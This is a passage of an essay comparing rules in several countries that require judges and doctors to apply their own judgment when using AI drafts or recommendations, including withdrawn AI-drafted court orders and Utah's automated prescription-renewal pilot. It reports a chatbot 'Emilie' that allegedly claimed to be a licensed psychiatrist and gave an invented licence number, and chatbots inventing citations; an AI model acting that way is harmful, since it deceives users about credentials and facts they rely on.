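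The guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots do not reason convincingly, an objection that better software would remove. A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) said that AI may support judicial decision-making but not replace it, a limit that applies however good the software is. The rule, as quoted by Legal Cheek, bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case and from displacing a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion.

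The ban on AI determining the outcome resembles the Loomis rule on determinative factors. The ban on AI displacing judicial reasoning seems to go further, since it could cover a judge who chose the winner herself but left the reasoning to a machine. The statement does not forbid AI drafts, but the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and may use only approved tools, according to Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

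American federal judges have looser rules. A task force of judges and court staff wrote interim guidance, which went out on July 31, 2025. The courts never published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance allows judges to use AI and experiment with it. It cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions. It also recommends that judges verify all output independently and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and it states that they are accountable for the result.

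These are suggestions, and they leave open whether writing an opinion is a core function. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). There is no permanent guidance yet. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the task force has made 30 recommendations and expects to offer more within a year.

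State courts have also made rules. New York's policy lets judges and staff use AI to help draft documents and summarise data, according to *A Code of Artificial Conduct*, but not to make judicial decisions, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *New York Courts Adopt First-Ever Policy on Artificial Intelligence*. In California, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025) presented a rule that requires any court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The rule covers staff for any purpose, but judges only for tasks outside their role of deciding cases. AI use in deciding cases, where the duty of independent judgment applies, falls under a separate standard, which in California is a recommendation rather than a binding rule.

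### The older duties behind the rules

Two American ethics opinions from 2023 derive their advice from duties that judges already had. The State Bar of Michigan's opinion JI-155 relies on the duty of competence, which it says requires judges to keep up with AI and take reasonable steps to ensure that they use it properly and lawfully. The opinion does not forbid any particular use, and its wording assumes that judges will base some of their judgment on AI tools. In Loomis, Justice Abrahamson would similarly have required judges to evaluate a risk tool before considering its score. A judge who trusts a program she knows nothing about would violate a duty of competence, but that duty alone would not stop a judge from deferring to a program she had studied and found reliable.

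West Virginia's Judicial Investigation Commission said in Advisory Opinion 2023-22 that a judge may use AI for research but not to decide the outcome of a case, and should take extreme care when using it to draft opinions or orders. The ban on letting AI decide follows from the duty to decide personally, the same duty at issue in Morgan.

Judicial codes also restrict where a judge may get information. The American Bar Association's model code, on which most states base their own, bars judges from investigating the facts of a case themselves and from considering most communications made outside the parties' presence. If a judge hearing an injury claim asks a chatbot whether a certain make of ladder tends to slip, the answer comes from outside the evidence, and neither side has a chance to challenge it. Even a chatbot's summary of the trial transcript could include facts that neither party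 put in evidence, because chatbots sometimes make them up.

In the European Union, the AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. High-risk software is subject to duties on matters such as documentation and human oversight. The classification excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from published rulings. Under Recital 61 of the Act, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty of its own, and this one does not settle how much a human must do. A judge who reads a machine's draft, finds nothing wrong and signs it has in one sense taken the final decision, but the recital leaves open whether that is enough.

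The American and English rules have the same problem. They forbid judges to let AI decide a case but generally allow them to use it for help with writing, even though a draft ruling already contains a proposed decision.

### Orders withdrawn over AI errors

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Lawyers in the two cases pointed out errors in the rulings. According to Particle.news' *Federal Judges Say Staff Used ChatGPT, Perplexity in Withdrawn Error-Filled Orders*, the errors included misquoted state law, references to people who were not parties, and misattributed quotations.

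Senator Grassley asked both judges to explain. Particle.news' *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry* summarises their letters. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without authorisation and that his chambers had issued the draft by mistake. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search program, as a drafting aid, and called posting the draft a lapse in oversight. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

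On that account, the failure in each case was that an order took effect before the judge's chambers had finished checking it, and neither judge knowingly adopted a machine's reasoning. The order still went out in the judge's name, and under the English guidance he would be responsible for it.

Neals then banned his clerks and interns from using generative AI and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. His rule should catch invented cases, because somebody has to find each case to print it. But it does little to show whether the judge has weighed the dispute himself. These drafts were discovered because of their errors. If the intern's draft had quoted real cases accurately, the lawyers would have had no reason to ask how Neals had reached his decision.

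In March 2026, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking citations that the parties had submitted. Judge Yvonne Campos of San Diego described the case, Campos v. Munoz, at a Stanford conference, and Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports her account. Campos took the decision as notice that judges who sign AI-generated work unchecked risk discipline. That would follow naturally from Anderson, which treated findings a judge adopts word for word as the court's own, so the judge should answer for any false citations in them.

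### Colombia's T-323

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judge's open use of ChatGPT. A mother had sued a health insurer to get her autistic son's treatment without the usual fees. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, ruled for the boy on appeal. His judgment included four questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers, one of which was that autistic children are exempt from paying for their therapies. He wrote that he used the program to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that he had checked its information.

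The Constitutional Court held that Padilla had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also held that AI may not replace human reasoning in judging, and that judges who use it must be open about it, verify its output and protect personal data. It told the body that runs Colombia's courts to issue guidelines.

Padilla's ruling had its own basis in statutes and precedent, and ChatGPT's answers agreed with it. But they would also have agreed if he had asked the program first and looked up the law afterwards. Horne's claim that the COMPAS score only corroborated his other grounds was hard to test for the same reason. The Colombian court made it important whether a judge consults the program before or after working out the decision, but a finished judgment is poor evidence of which came first.

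### Whether checking a draft is enough

The Superior Court in Los Angeles has been testing Learned Hand, a program named after the American judge. A judge uploads the documents in a case, and the program outlines the issues, identifies the disputed facts and drafts a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that California judges may release before a hearing so that the lawyers know what they have to argue against. The court requires judges to review and edit the drafts, and its presiding judge has promised that the program will not compromise their independence.

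John Kralik, a retired judge of that court, disagrees in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026). He reports that the county's district attorney fears a draft could predispose a judge to its result. A serving judge, who would speak only anonymously, feared that a draft could become a psychological anchor the judge would have to overcome. On this view, a judge has to form an opinion of the case before seeing the machine's proposal.

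Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind Learned Hand, compares the program to a law clerk for judges who can't afford one. The argument is strong because judges have long worked from clerks' drafts, and few people would say that a judge who reads and revises such a draft has failed to judge.

Heavy workloads are another reason to use drafts. Saxena reports that speakers at the Stanford conference described judges who face more than 100 cases on some mornings, with three-quarters of litigants lacking a lawyer. A judge with three minutes for a case will not form much of a view without a draft, and may understand the dispute better with one. A tentative ruling also lets both sides challenge the result before it becomes final, a chance the livestock agents in Morgan did not have.

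Kralik answers that he could train his research attorneys, who do a clerk's work in Los Angeles, and discard their bad drafts. He trusted his last research attorney because she knew his approach and worked as an extension of it. Her drafts applied views he had already formed, which helps his case. But he came to trust them because of her record, which weakens his case, since Klapper's customers could say the same of a program that had served them well.

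His point about scale is harder to answer. If one clerk misreads a precedent, the mistake affects one judge's cases, but a program's error could mislead a whole court in the same direction. Klapper has said he hopes people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. Kralik thinks differences between trial judges are useful when the law is unsettled, because appeal courts can learn from several attempts at the same problem.

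Kralik also argues that California law requires human judges, because the state constitution reserves the office for members of the bar or former judges, and state statutes give judges the duty to hear and decide cases. This settles who has authority but not how much assessment that person must do, since a judge who signs every draft is still a human judge.

A judge can verify a citation in an AI-generated draft by looking it up and a quoted fact by finding it in the file, but she can verify a conclusion only by working out for herself whether it follows. The draft may also leave out a party's best argument, which she will not discover by checking what is on the page. To verify a draft on a contested issue, she therefore has to assess the case herself, and the dispute is only about whether she must do so before reading the draft. That depends largely on whether people who have seen an answer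 can still work the problem out independently, which researchers have tested.

The order matters much less when a judge already knows what a right answer looks like. Birss could check ChatGPT's text against his own knowledge of the law. Federal judges are exploring AI for drafting jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A judge who knows her case can check a procedural history against the court's file without being steered towards either side. Deciding which of two witnesses to believe is different, because she can check a draft only against her own view of the evidence.

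The American and English rules do not require judges to form a view before reading an AI draft. England's duty to read the underlying documents comes closest, but a judge could comply by reading the draft first and then searching the documents for whatever supports it. ADR Services, a private company where Kralik now works, avoids the problem by forbidding its arbitrators to delegate factual findings, legal conclusions, credibility judgments or the drafting of awards to AI.

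Any rule about the order would be hard to enforce while judges keep their use of AI private. Harry Surden, a law professor, told the Stanford conference that over 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once. Campos told the conference that 10 to 12% of the 135 San Diego judges surveyed had responded, and that most were unwilling to discuss the subject.

In England, judges do not generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment. Kralik wants them to tell the parties whenever they use a program that imitates judicial decision-making. Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, Illinois, has partly done this with a standing order that explains how she uses AI, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. She uses it to edit, summarise and research, and says she never delegates decisions to it. She thought it unfair to expect lawyers to disclose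 their use of AI without disclosing her own. But a litigant cannot learn from a general notice like this whether or how the judge used AI in a particular case.

To make judges decide first, a court could have the software withhold its draft until the judge enters a provisional result and the main reason for it. A hurried judge could type one line and move on, but the court would still have a dated record of what she thought before she saw the draft. Nobody had such a record for Horne or Padilla.

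## What medical boards require of doctors who use AI

A doctor is less able than a judge to keep her use of AI private, because she must keep records of each patient's care, and the board that licenses her can inspect them. The board can restrict or revoke her licence if she falls below the standard of care, the level of skill and care that law and medical boards expect of a competent doctor. Each American state has its own board or boards and its own law. The fullest advice to these boards on AI is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the non-profit organisation that represents them.

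The FSMB's ethics committee, which drafted the report, held that AI may change how doctors meet their responsibilities but does not change the responsibilities themselves. The section on accountability applies this view to AI recommendations, and some of its clauses are much firmer than others.

### The accountability clauses

Medical boards regulate doctors, not tools, so the doctor is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm that follows. The closer a tool's work comes to practising medicine, the more boards should scrutinise the doctor who uses it. Software that proposes a diagnosis would need much more attention than scheduling software.

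The committee also expects the doctor to learn about the tool's design, training data and outputs, so that she can judge how reliable it is and notice bias. Justice Abrahamson wanted something similar from judges in Loomis, but she would have required them to explain their evaluation on the record in each case.

If a tool recommends a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat and the doctor prescribes it, she should be ready to explain why. If her only rationale is the tool's recommendation, her decision "may not be within the standard of care", "no matter how positive the outcome may be". This rule makes sense for a licensing board, which has to decide whether a doctor is safe to go on treating people, because a doctor who prescribes without thinking may harm the next patient even if this one does well. It would be an odd rule for a malpractice suit, where a patient generally has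 to show harm.

If a doctor decides against a blood thinner that the AI recommended, she should record her reasons and be prepared to defend them if the patient then has a stroke. Her reason should generally be that following the recommendation would have fallen below the standard of care. She cannot ignore the AI's output, because the patient's record must show how she used it.

The FSMB therefore wants reasons from doctors both when they follow an AI recommendation and when they depart from it. Neither Loomis nor Samsa requires as much. A Wisconsin judge has to justify the sentence, but need not explain why she agreed or disagreed with the score. If a hospital asked for reasons only when doctors overrode a tool, a tired doctor could save herself trouble by accepting whatever it recommended.

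A doctor who departs from the tool's recommendation still has a heavier burden than one who follows it. She must write down her rationale and will usually have to argue that the recommendation was substandard, while a doctor who agrees must only be ready to give a rationale. Yet many medical decisions have more than one acceptable answer. For example, the tool might recommend a twice-daily blood thinner when the doctor prefers a once-daily one because her patient forgets his evening pills. She can probably argue that the twice-daily drug was wrong for this patient, but accepting it is easier than making that argument.

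In its firmest clause, which has no "may" in it, the committee wrote that "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" violates a doctor's professional duties. This plainly forbids rubber-stamping. It also seems to forbid the more defensible practice of carefully studying a tool's track record and then accepting its outputs without looking at each one. But the committee did not define what applying judgment involves. A radiologist who reads a whole scan before looking at the software's marks and one who glances only at the marked spots could both claim to have applied judgment to the output.

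Some AI tools make calculations too complex for anyone to follow. The committee did not want boards to ban these "black boxes", because the tools may still help patients. A doctor who uses one does not have to trace its steps, but she should offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output" and explain why her decision to follow or ignore that output meets the standard of care.

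A doctor can often explain her decision by pointing to the patient's symptoms and test results. Interpreting how the software reached its output is harder. Suppose software detects a weak heart from an electrical tracing that looks normal to every cardiologist. The doctor can explain that the software learned from many tracings paired with ultrasound scans, but that doesn't explain how it reached this particular output. If a board pressed her for more, she could only guess. Ordering an ultrasound would show better judgment, and a board would do well to accept that instead of a guess about the software.

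### What force the report has

The FSMB's House of Delegates, with members from all 70 of the country's state medical and osteopathic boards, adopted the report in April 2024. FSMB (2024) presented it as recommended best practices, which do not bind the boards, and the committee warned boards against overreach. To discipline a doctor, a board must charge her under its own state's law, though it could cite the report as evidence of what the profession expects.

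California law requires less disclosure than the FSMB recommends. The FSMB wants doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI and to get consent before using a tool in a patient's care. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (August 2026 edition), the state's Medical Practice Act lets doctors use AI as a tool and does not specifically require them to tell patients. A separate statute requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI, but exempts those that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. Patients who receive a reviewed message without a disclaimer cannot tell that AI wrote it or how carefully anyone read it.

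### Regulators and professional bodies elsewhere

Regulators in other countries agree that responsibility stays with the doctor, but they differ on how much she must check, how well she must understand the tool, and what she must tell the patient.

Ahpra, the agency that regulates health practitioners in Australia, is closest to the FSMB on checking AI output. Its 2024 guidance tells practitioners to apply human judgment to any AI output, even when the country's medicines regulator has approved the tool. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, relies mainly on its ordinary standards and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. One of those standards, directly relevant to automated refills, allows a doctor to issue a prescription, including a repeat prescription, only if she knows enough about the patient's health and is satisfied that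 the drug will meet the patient's needs.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations with no disciplinary power, endorsed the principle of a "physician in the loop" in its 2025 statement on AI. This principle protects doctors' authority, but a doctor can have the final say over every decision and still check very few of them.

The American Medical Association (AMA), another professional body without licensing powers, took two positions in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. At its annual meeting, its delegates adopted policies stating that AI should assist doctors under their oversight and not make decisions autonomously. In October it released a framework for agentic AI, software that carries out tasks on its own. The framework's central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority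 should be earned through evidence" and that oversight can change as the evidence does. Under this framework, a clinic could have its doctors check fewer outputs as evidence of a tool's reliability grew. Under the FSMB's clause on "any output", a tool's good record would not excuse them from checking.

Ahpra asks doctors to understand less about an AI tool than the FSMB does, and its standard is one they can meet. A doctor should know enough to use the tool safely, which means at least reading the product information on how the developers trained and tested it, what it is for and where it should not be used. She need not interpret each output. In Canada, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia's interim guidance says doctors should be able to judge whether a result is clinically appropriate, and should explain to patients how their tools work and what their limits are.

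The British Columbia college also wants doctors to be open about how much they rely on AI tools for clinical decisions. This requires more than disclosing that AI was used, because a doctor who lets the software decide her diagnoses would have to tell her patients so. Ahpra's requirements depend on how the AI is used. A doctor need not give technical details about software that helps her read a scan, but if she wants AI to record the consultation, she has to explain more and involve the patient in the decision. According to Imaging Technology News, the AMA calls for "appropriate disclosure and documentation" when AI directly affects care, which largely leaves open what counts as appropriate and who decides.

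### Laws on clinicians' review

In 2025, states went beyond advice and passed laws on AI in health care. Human oversight was among the laws' aims, as the law firm Mintz explains in *From Innovation To Regulation*. A Texas law from that year lets doctors use AI in diagnosis if they review all the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois forbids therapists to use AI-generated treatment plans unless they have reviewed and approved them. Some states also require a doctor to make the final decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care, but the value of such rules is in doubt because insurers' doctors have approved denials in bulk.

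None of this establishes what a review has to involve. California's legislature came close to doing so in 2026 and then retreated. According to the Medical Board of California's May summary, the April draft of Assembly Bill 1979 would have required clinics and hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision support system, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on such a system.

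Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different version on September 30. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires a clinic to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". It protects clinicians' ability to exercise judgment, whereas the April draft concerned what they actually do. A clinic whose doctors have the time and power to override its software complies even if they accept every recommendation without reading it, but a clinic that gave them twenty seconds per patient might not comply.

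*Keeping Humans In The Loop: California Sets New Ground Rules For AI In Healthcare* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, described the law as requiring steps to ensure that a provider actually exercises such judgment. That description is closer to the draft. Doctors in California still have their own duty to assess their patients, but it comes from the older standard of care, not from this law.

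The new law also bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, and it gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over doctors who violate it. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for relying, or declining to rely, on a decision support system. He objected that it was impractical to test whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the worker's decision, and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. A clinic that punished a doctor for overriding its software would arguably breach AB 1979 anyway, but the doctor would have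 to persuade a licensing board to act, instead of bringing her own complaint to the labor commissioner.

### Discipline

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed the first enforcement action by a state medical board alleging that a chatbot had practised medicine without authorisation. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes the complaint against Character Technologies, whose chatbot "Emilie" allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave an invented licence number and offered to carry out assessments. The company maintains that its characters are fictional and that users see disclaimers. Because the case concerns software accused of posing as a doctor, its result will not settle what a board should do about a real doctor who accepts AI recommendations without thinking.

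Boards would find that kind of case hard to bring. They depend heavily on complaints, and a patient who got better has no reason to make one, so boards will rarely use the FSMB's clause about good outcomes. If a board did investigate, it might find a sensible rationale that software had written, since doctors increasingly use AI to draft their notes. The same difficulty arises when judges use AI to write drafts.

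If a doctor follows an AI tool's recommendation and documents nothing, a board could charge her with keeping inadequate records, which would be easier than proving what she was thinking. Inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019, according to the FSMB. The committee also recommended that developers design tools that boards can audit, so that a board can determine whether a doctor who relied on one fell below the standard of care.

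### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

All these rules assume that a doctor sees the recommendation before it affects the patient. Since the start of 2026, Utah has been testing a system designed to work eventually without a doctor. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive regulations for companies testing AI, and it did so for Doctronic, a health technology start-up.

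A patient who needs a refill confirms that he is in Utah, and a chatbot asks him about his symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether he has been taking the drug. If the software finds no problem, it can send the renewal to his pharmacy for a $4 fee. The software can renew about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but not pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injectables. Under the original plan, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software would handle that class alone. Reviewers would then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Zinsmaster (2026) in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

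Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of this after the launch. On April 20, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a clinical reassessment, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Patients who refill without a reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

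The next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the state refused to suspend the pilot. The response describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Officials reasoned that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor's review of every refill kept it "at the standard of care". That is a fair answer for the first phase, but it cannot justify the third, in which most refills would get no such review.

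The letter also reminded the board that its role is advisory. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues had in effect been told "you don't have a say in it". The newspaper reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The state says it had several medical professionals review the design beforehand and adopted many of their changes.

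### The case for the pilots

Supporters of AI prescriptions expect easier access, lower costs and fewer delays, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). They also want to free doctors for more important work. People who run out of blood pressure pills often stop taking them, so slow refills can also harm patients.

The safeguards are substantial. The software may only continue an existing prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients must still see a doctor regularly. A patient or pharmacist can ask for a human review at any time, and the rules require a label so that the pharmacist can tell which renewals came from the software, according to Drug Topics (2026). News From The States reported that when the state answered the board, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside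 testers had found potential weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit.

The best argument for the pilot is that its software, which asks every patient about side effects, may well do more than many practices now do for refills. The board described what a careful doctor does, but in many practices staff renew routine prescriptions under a standing protocol, or a doctor approves a batch between appointments. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the software runs more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit.

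He also called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which the company's evidence could not support. Doctronic reported that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Those cases were not refill requests, and agreement with doctors cannot show that a system is safer than they are.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

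At those rates, out of 1,000 requests the software would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information before approving roughly 65 of them. If doctors reviewed only a tenth of the renewals, about 58 of those 65 would reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review. Most might be harmless, since a doctor can want a test result without thinking a refill is dangerous, and the software may improve before the final phase.

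The 91% agreement rate may also make the software look better than it is. The doctors judged from information the software had gathered, similar to how Henry Wallace worked from findings his staff had drafted. They were also reviewing an existing recommendation, and trials of automation bias among clinicians give some reason to expect that this increased agreement.

Rubber-stamping matters more when doctors' agreement with the software determines how quickly their review is reduced. Utah has since approved further pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions for acne after scoring photographs of a patient's face. According to Holland & Knight, doctors review all of its prescriptions at first and as few as 10% by the last phase. The company can advance only if doctors agree with the software 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops". Under that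 test, the company can reduce review sooner if doctors sign everything than if they check carefully and find faults. The state could avoid this by having doctors make their own decision on a sample of patients before they see the software's.

Other states are moving in different directions. In March, Iowa lawmakers advanced a bill to license AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that the bill's only supporter at the hearing, a lobbyist for the think tank that wrote the model bill, argued that such systems could help areas short of doctors. California's AB 1979 forbids clinics to let AI perform licensed functions independently, so a clinic there that adopted the last phase of Utah's design would conflict with it.

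### The objections and the workgroup

On July 30, 2026, eleven organisations asked the FSMB to press state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until somebody had reviewed their legality and safety. In a letter published by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that signed it, they argued that designs like Utah's make human review intermittent instead of continuous. They also complained that public evidence for the systems relies on simulations and companies' own studies, and that a patient may struggle to find out who is responsible for a mistake.

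The signatories were just as worried about what happens when doctors keep reviewing renewals. They wrote that managers in busy clinics may press doctors to approve outputs quickly, until supervision is "little more than rubber-stamp approval". If that is right, keeping a doctor on every renewal would not protect patients much. The signatories therefore asked boards to require proof that oversight is substantive, with records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject an output. Such records would identify a doctor who never disagrees, but they would not show whether a doctor who occasionally disagrees had assessed the cases she approved.

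In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) took a softer position, urging Utah's board to push for strong safeguards and preserve doctors' oversight.

The FSMB had already begun to reconsider its advice. On May 19 it announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, focusing particularly on tools that perform clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". According to the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026), the group will examine disclosure, documentation, the qualifications and duties of supervising practitioners, and "applicable standards of care for AI tools".

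The last of these goes beyond the 2024 report, under which boards regulate doctors but not tools. That approach works as long as a doctor chooses to use the software and reads what it produces. In the last phase of the Utah pilot, no licensed professional decides on most of the refills, so no doctor can give a rationale or apply judgment to the output. According to Holland & Knight, the state's agreements suspend some enforcement of its licensing rules but do not change the standard of care. If a refill that no doctor saw falls below that standard, the 2024 report does not make clear whom a board should hold responsible.

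## The view that following a recommendation without reasons of one's own is a breach

Outside pilots like Utah's, a doctor or judge usually makes the decision, but her only reason for it may be that the software recommended it. On the strict view, this rubber-stamping breaches the duty of independent judgment even if the recommendation was good. A judge also breaches the duty on this view if she skips the file because she has studied the tool's track record and trusts it.

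Four arguments support the strict view. People often treat them as one argument, but they rest on different premises and require slightly different things of the professional.

### Authority

The law gives the power to sentence to a judge, and a patient puts himself in the care of a particular doctor. Someone who holds a power on these terms may not pass it on without the consent of whoever gave it. A judge who adopts a tool's recommendation without forming a view of her own has in effect let the tool decide, and so has passed on her power to sentence without that consent.

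The High Court reasoned this way in Lavender when it struck down a decision that the minister had signed but left to a colleague. *The Automated Administrative State* describes a case in Arkansas, where a state agency adopted software that cut the home care of disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The software reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how it worked. The agency still had legal authority over home care, but its officials could hardly have been judging what that man needed.

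On this view, a judge's power to refuse a tool's recommendation means little if she never considers using it. She might object that she did decide, because she chose to follow the tool and could have refused, but the minister in Lavender could have refused too.

The argument has a limit, though, because whoever gives a power can also allow its holder to share it. A patient can ask his doctor to follow whatever the software recommends, and a legislature could let judges do the same. If the duty rests on authority alone, it is only as strict as the person or body that gave the power wants it to be.

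### Answerability

When a judge sends a man to jail, he can reasonably ask her why. Her power over him means she owes him reasons for how she used it, and they must be reasons she actually holds. If she can say only that the tool gave him an eight, she can explain what caused the order but can't give him the justification she owes him.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) offer a philosophical basis for this view in *The Responsibilities of Agents*. They argue that being morally responsible for an act means that others may properly demand an account of one's reasons and intentions, in terms they can understand. They draw on the philosopher Angela Smith, for whom a responsible person is "open, in principle, to demands for justification". On this account, a judge who says she takes full responsibility for an order but cannot say why she made it has accepted the blame without giving the reasons that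 others may demand of her.

Writers on public law reach a similar conclusion. In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI still have a duty to defend their reasoning, and that AI sometimes makes this duty harder to satisfy. One of his examples is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A flag may be a good reason to investigate a claim, but an official who accuses a parent of fraud needs to be able to tell her what she did. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing algorithmic decision making in administrative law*, likewise warns that people may not get the reasons the law entitles them to, although he thinks AI might prompt lawyers to rethink how officials give reasons.

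Even though software can now write reasons, a judge has to hold them herself because people dispute them. Suppose a judge orders a man detained, and the written reason is that he missed two court dates. He then shows that he was in hospital both times. If she detained him because of the missed dates, she now has grounds to change her mind, but if she only signed a machine's paragraph about them, she has nothing to reconsider, since they were never why she detained him.

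### The human check as a safeguard

Institutions often promise that a qualified person will check a tool's output, and people who might have objected to the tool alone accept it on those terms. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS scores on the expectation that they would disregard a score where it did not fit, and Utah officials defended their pilot by pointing out that a doctor reviewed every refill. A reviewer who signs without checking gives no protection against the tool's errors, so she breaks the promise even in the many cases where the output is right.

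Later checks on a decision may depend on the human reviewer's own check. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada programme that uses AI to help decide benefits appeals. It quotes a news report in which experts warned that a lazy reviewer could rubber-stamp a mistaken ruling that a court could not overturn, because the court may not substitute its own judgment for that of the referee who heard the appeal. Chief Justice Hughes made the same connection in Morgan when he explained why courts trust an official's findings.

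This argument requires less of the reviewer than answerability does. She must check in a way that would catch errors, but she need not build her own case for the result. The argument also assumes that she can catch errors. If she can't, the promise was worthless from the start, and whoever made it is mainly at fault.

### The professional relationship

Two legal scholars, Frank Pasquale and Sylvie Delacroix, argue that professionals such as doctors and lawyers owe the people they serve attention to what those people want and who they are, as well as correct answers. A professional who passes on a machine's output without thinking about it supplies at best a correct answer, and so falls short even when the answer is right.

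Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, attacks two assumptions behind efforts to replace professionals with software. The first, which he calls reductionism, is that a job is a bundle of tasks, each of which consists of taking in information, processing it and acting. The second, functionalism, is that only results matter, not how somebody reached them. Both depend on the goal already being settled, but doctors and patients often have to work out what the goal is.

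Pasquale's example is a patient with advanced heart failure and a faulty valve. Open-heart surgery offers a 10% chance of living eleven more months, and without it the patient will probably die within three months. Software might estimate those odds very well, but someone must still judge whether that chance is worth the operation. Pasquale would refuse surgery that offered only a 2% chance of five months, but he accepts that another patient might not. A doctor who simply adopts a recommendation to operate has made a decision that was largely the patient's to make.

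Pasquale objects to software that replaces professionals but accepts software that supports them, such as a system that supplies data on drug interactions. His argument needs only a small extension to cover a doctor who still signs the order, because if she adds nothing to the software's output, it has effectively replaced her. He also describes a bargain in which professionals get autonomy in return for advanced training, keeping up with their field and loyalty to their clients. A doctor who merely forwards recommendations keeps the autonomy while contributing little of what she promised.

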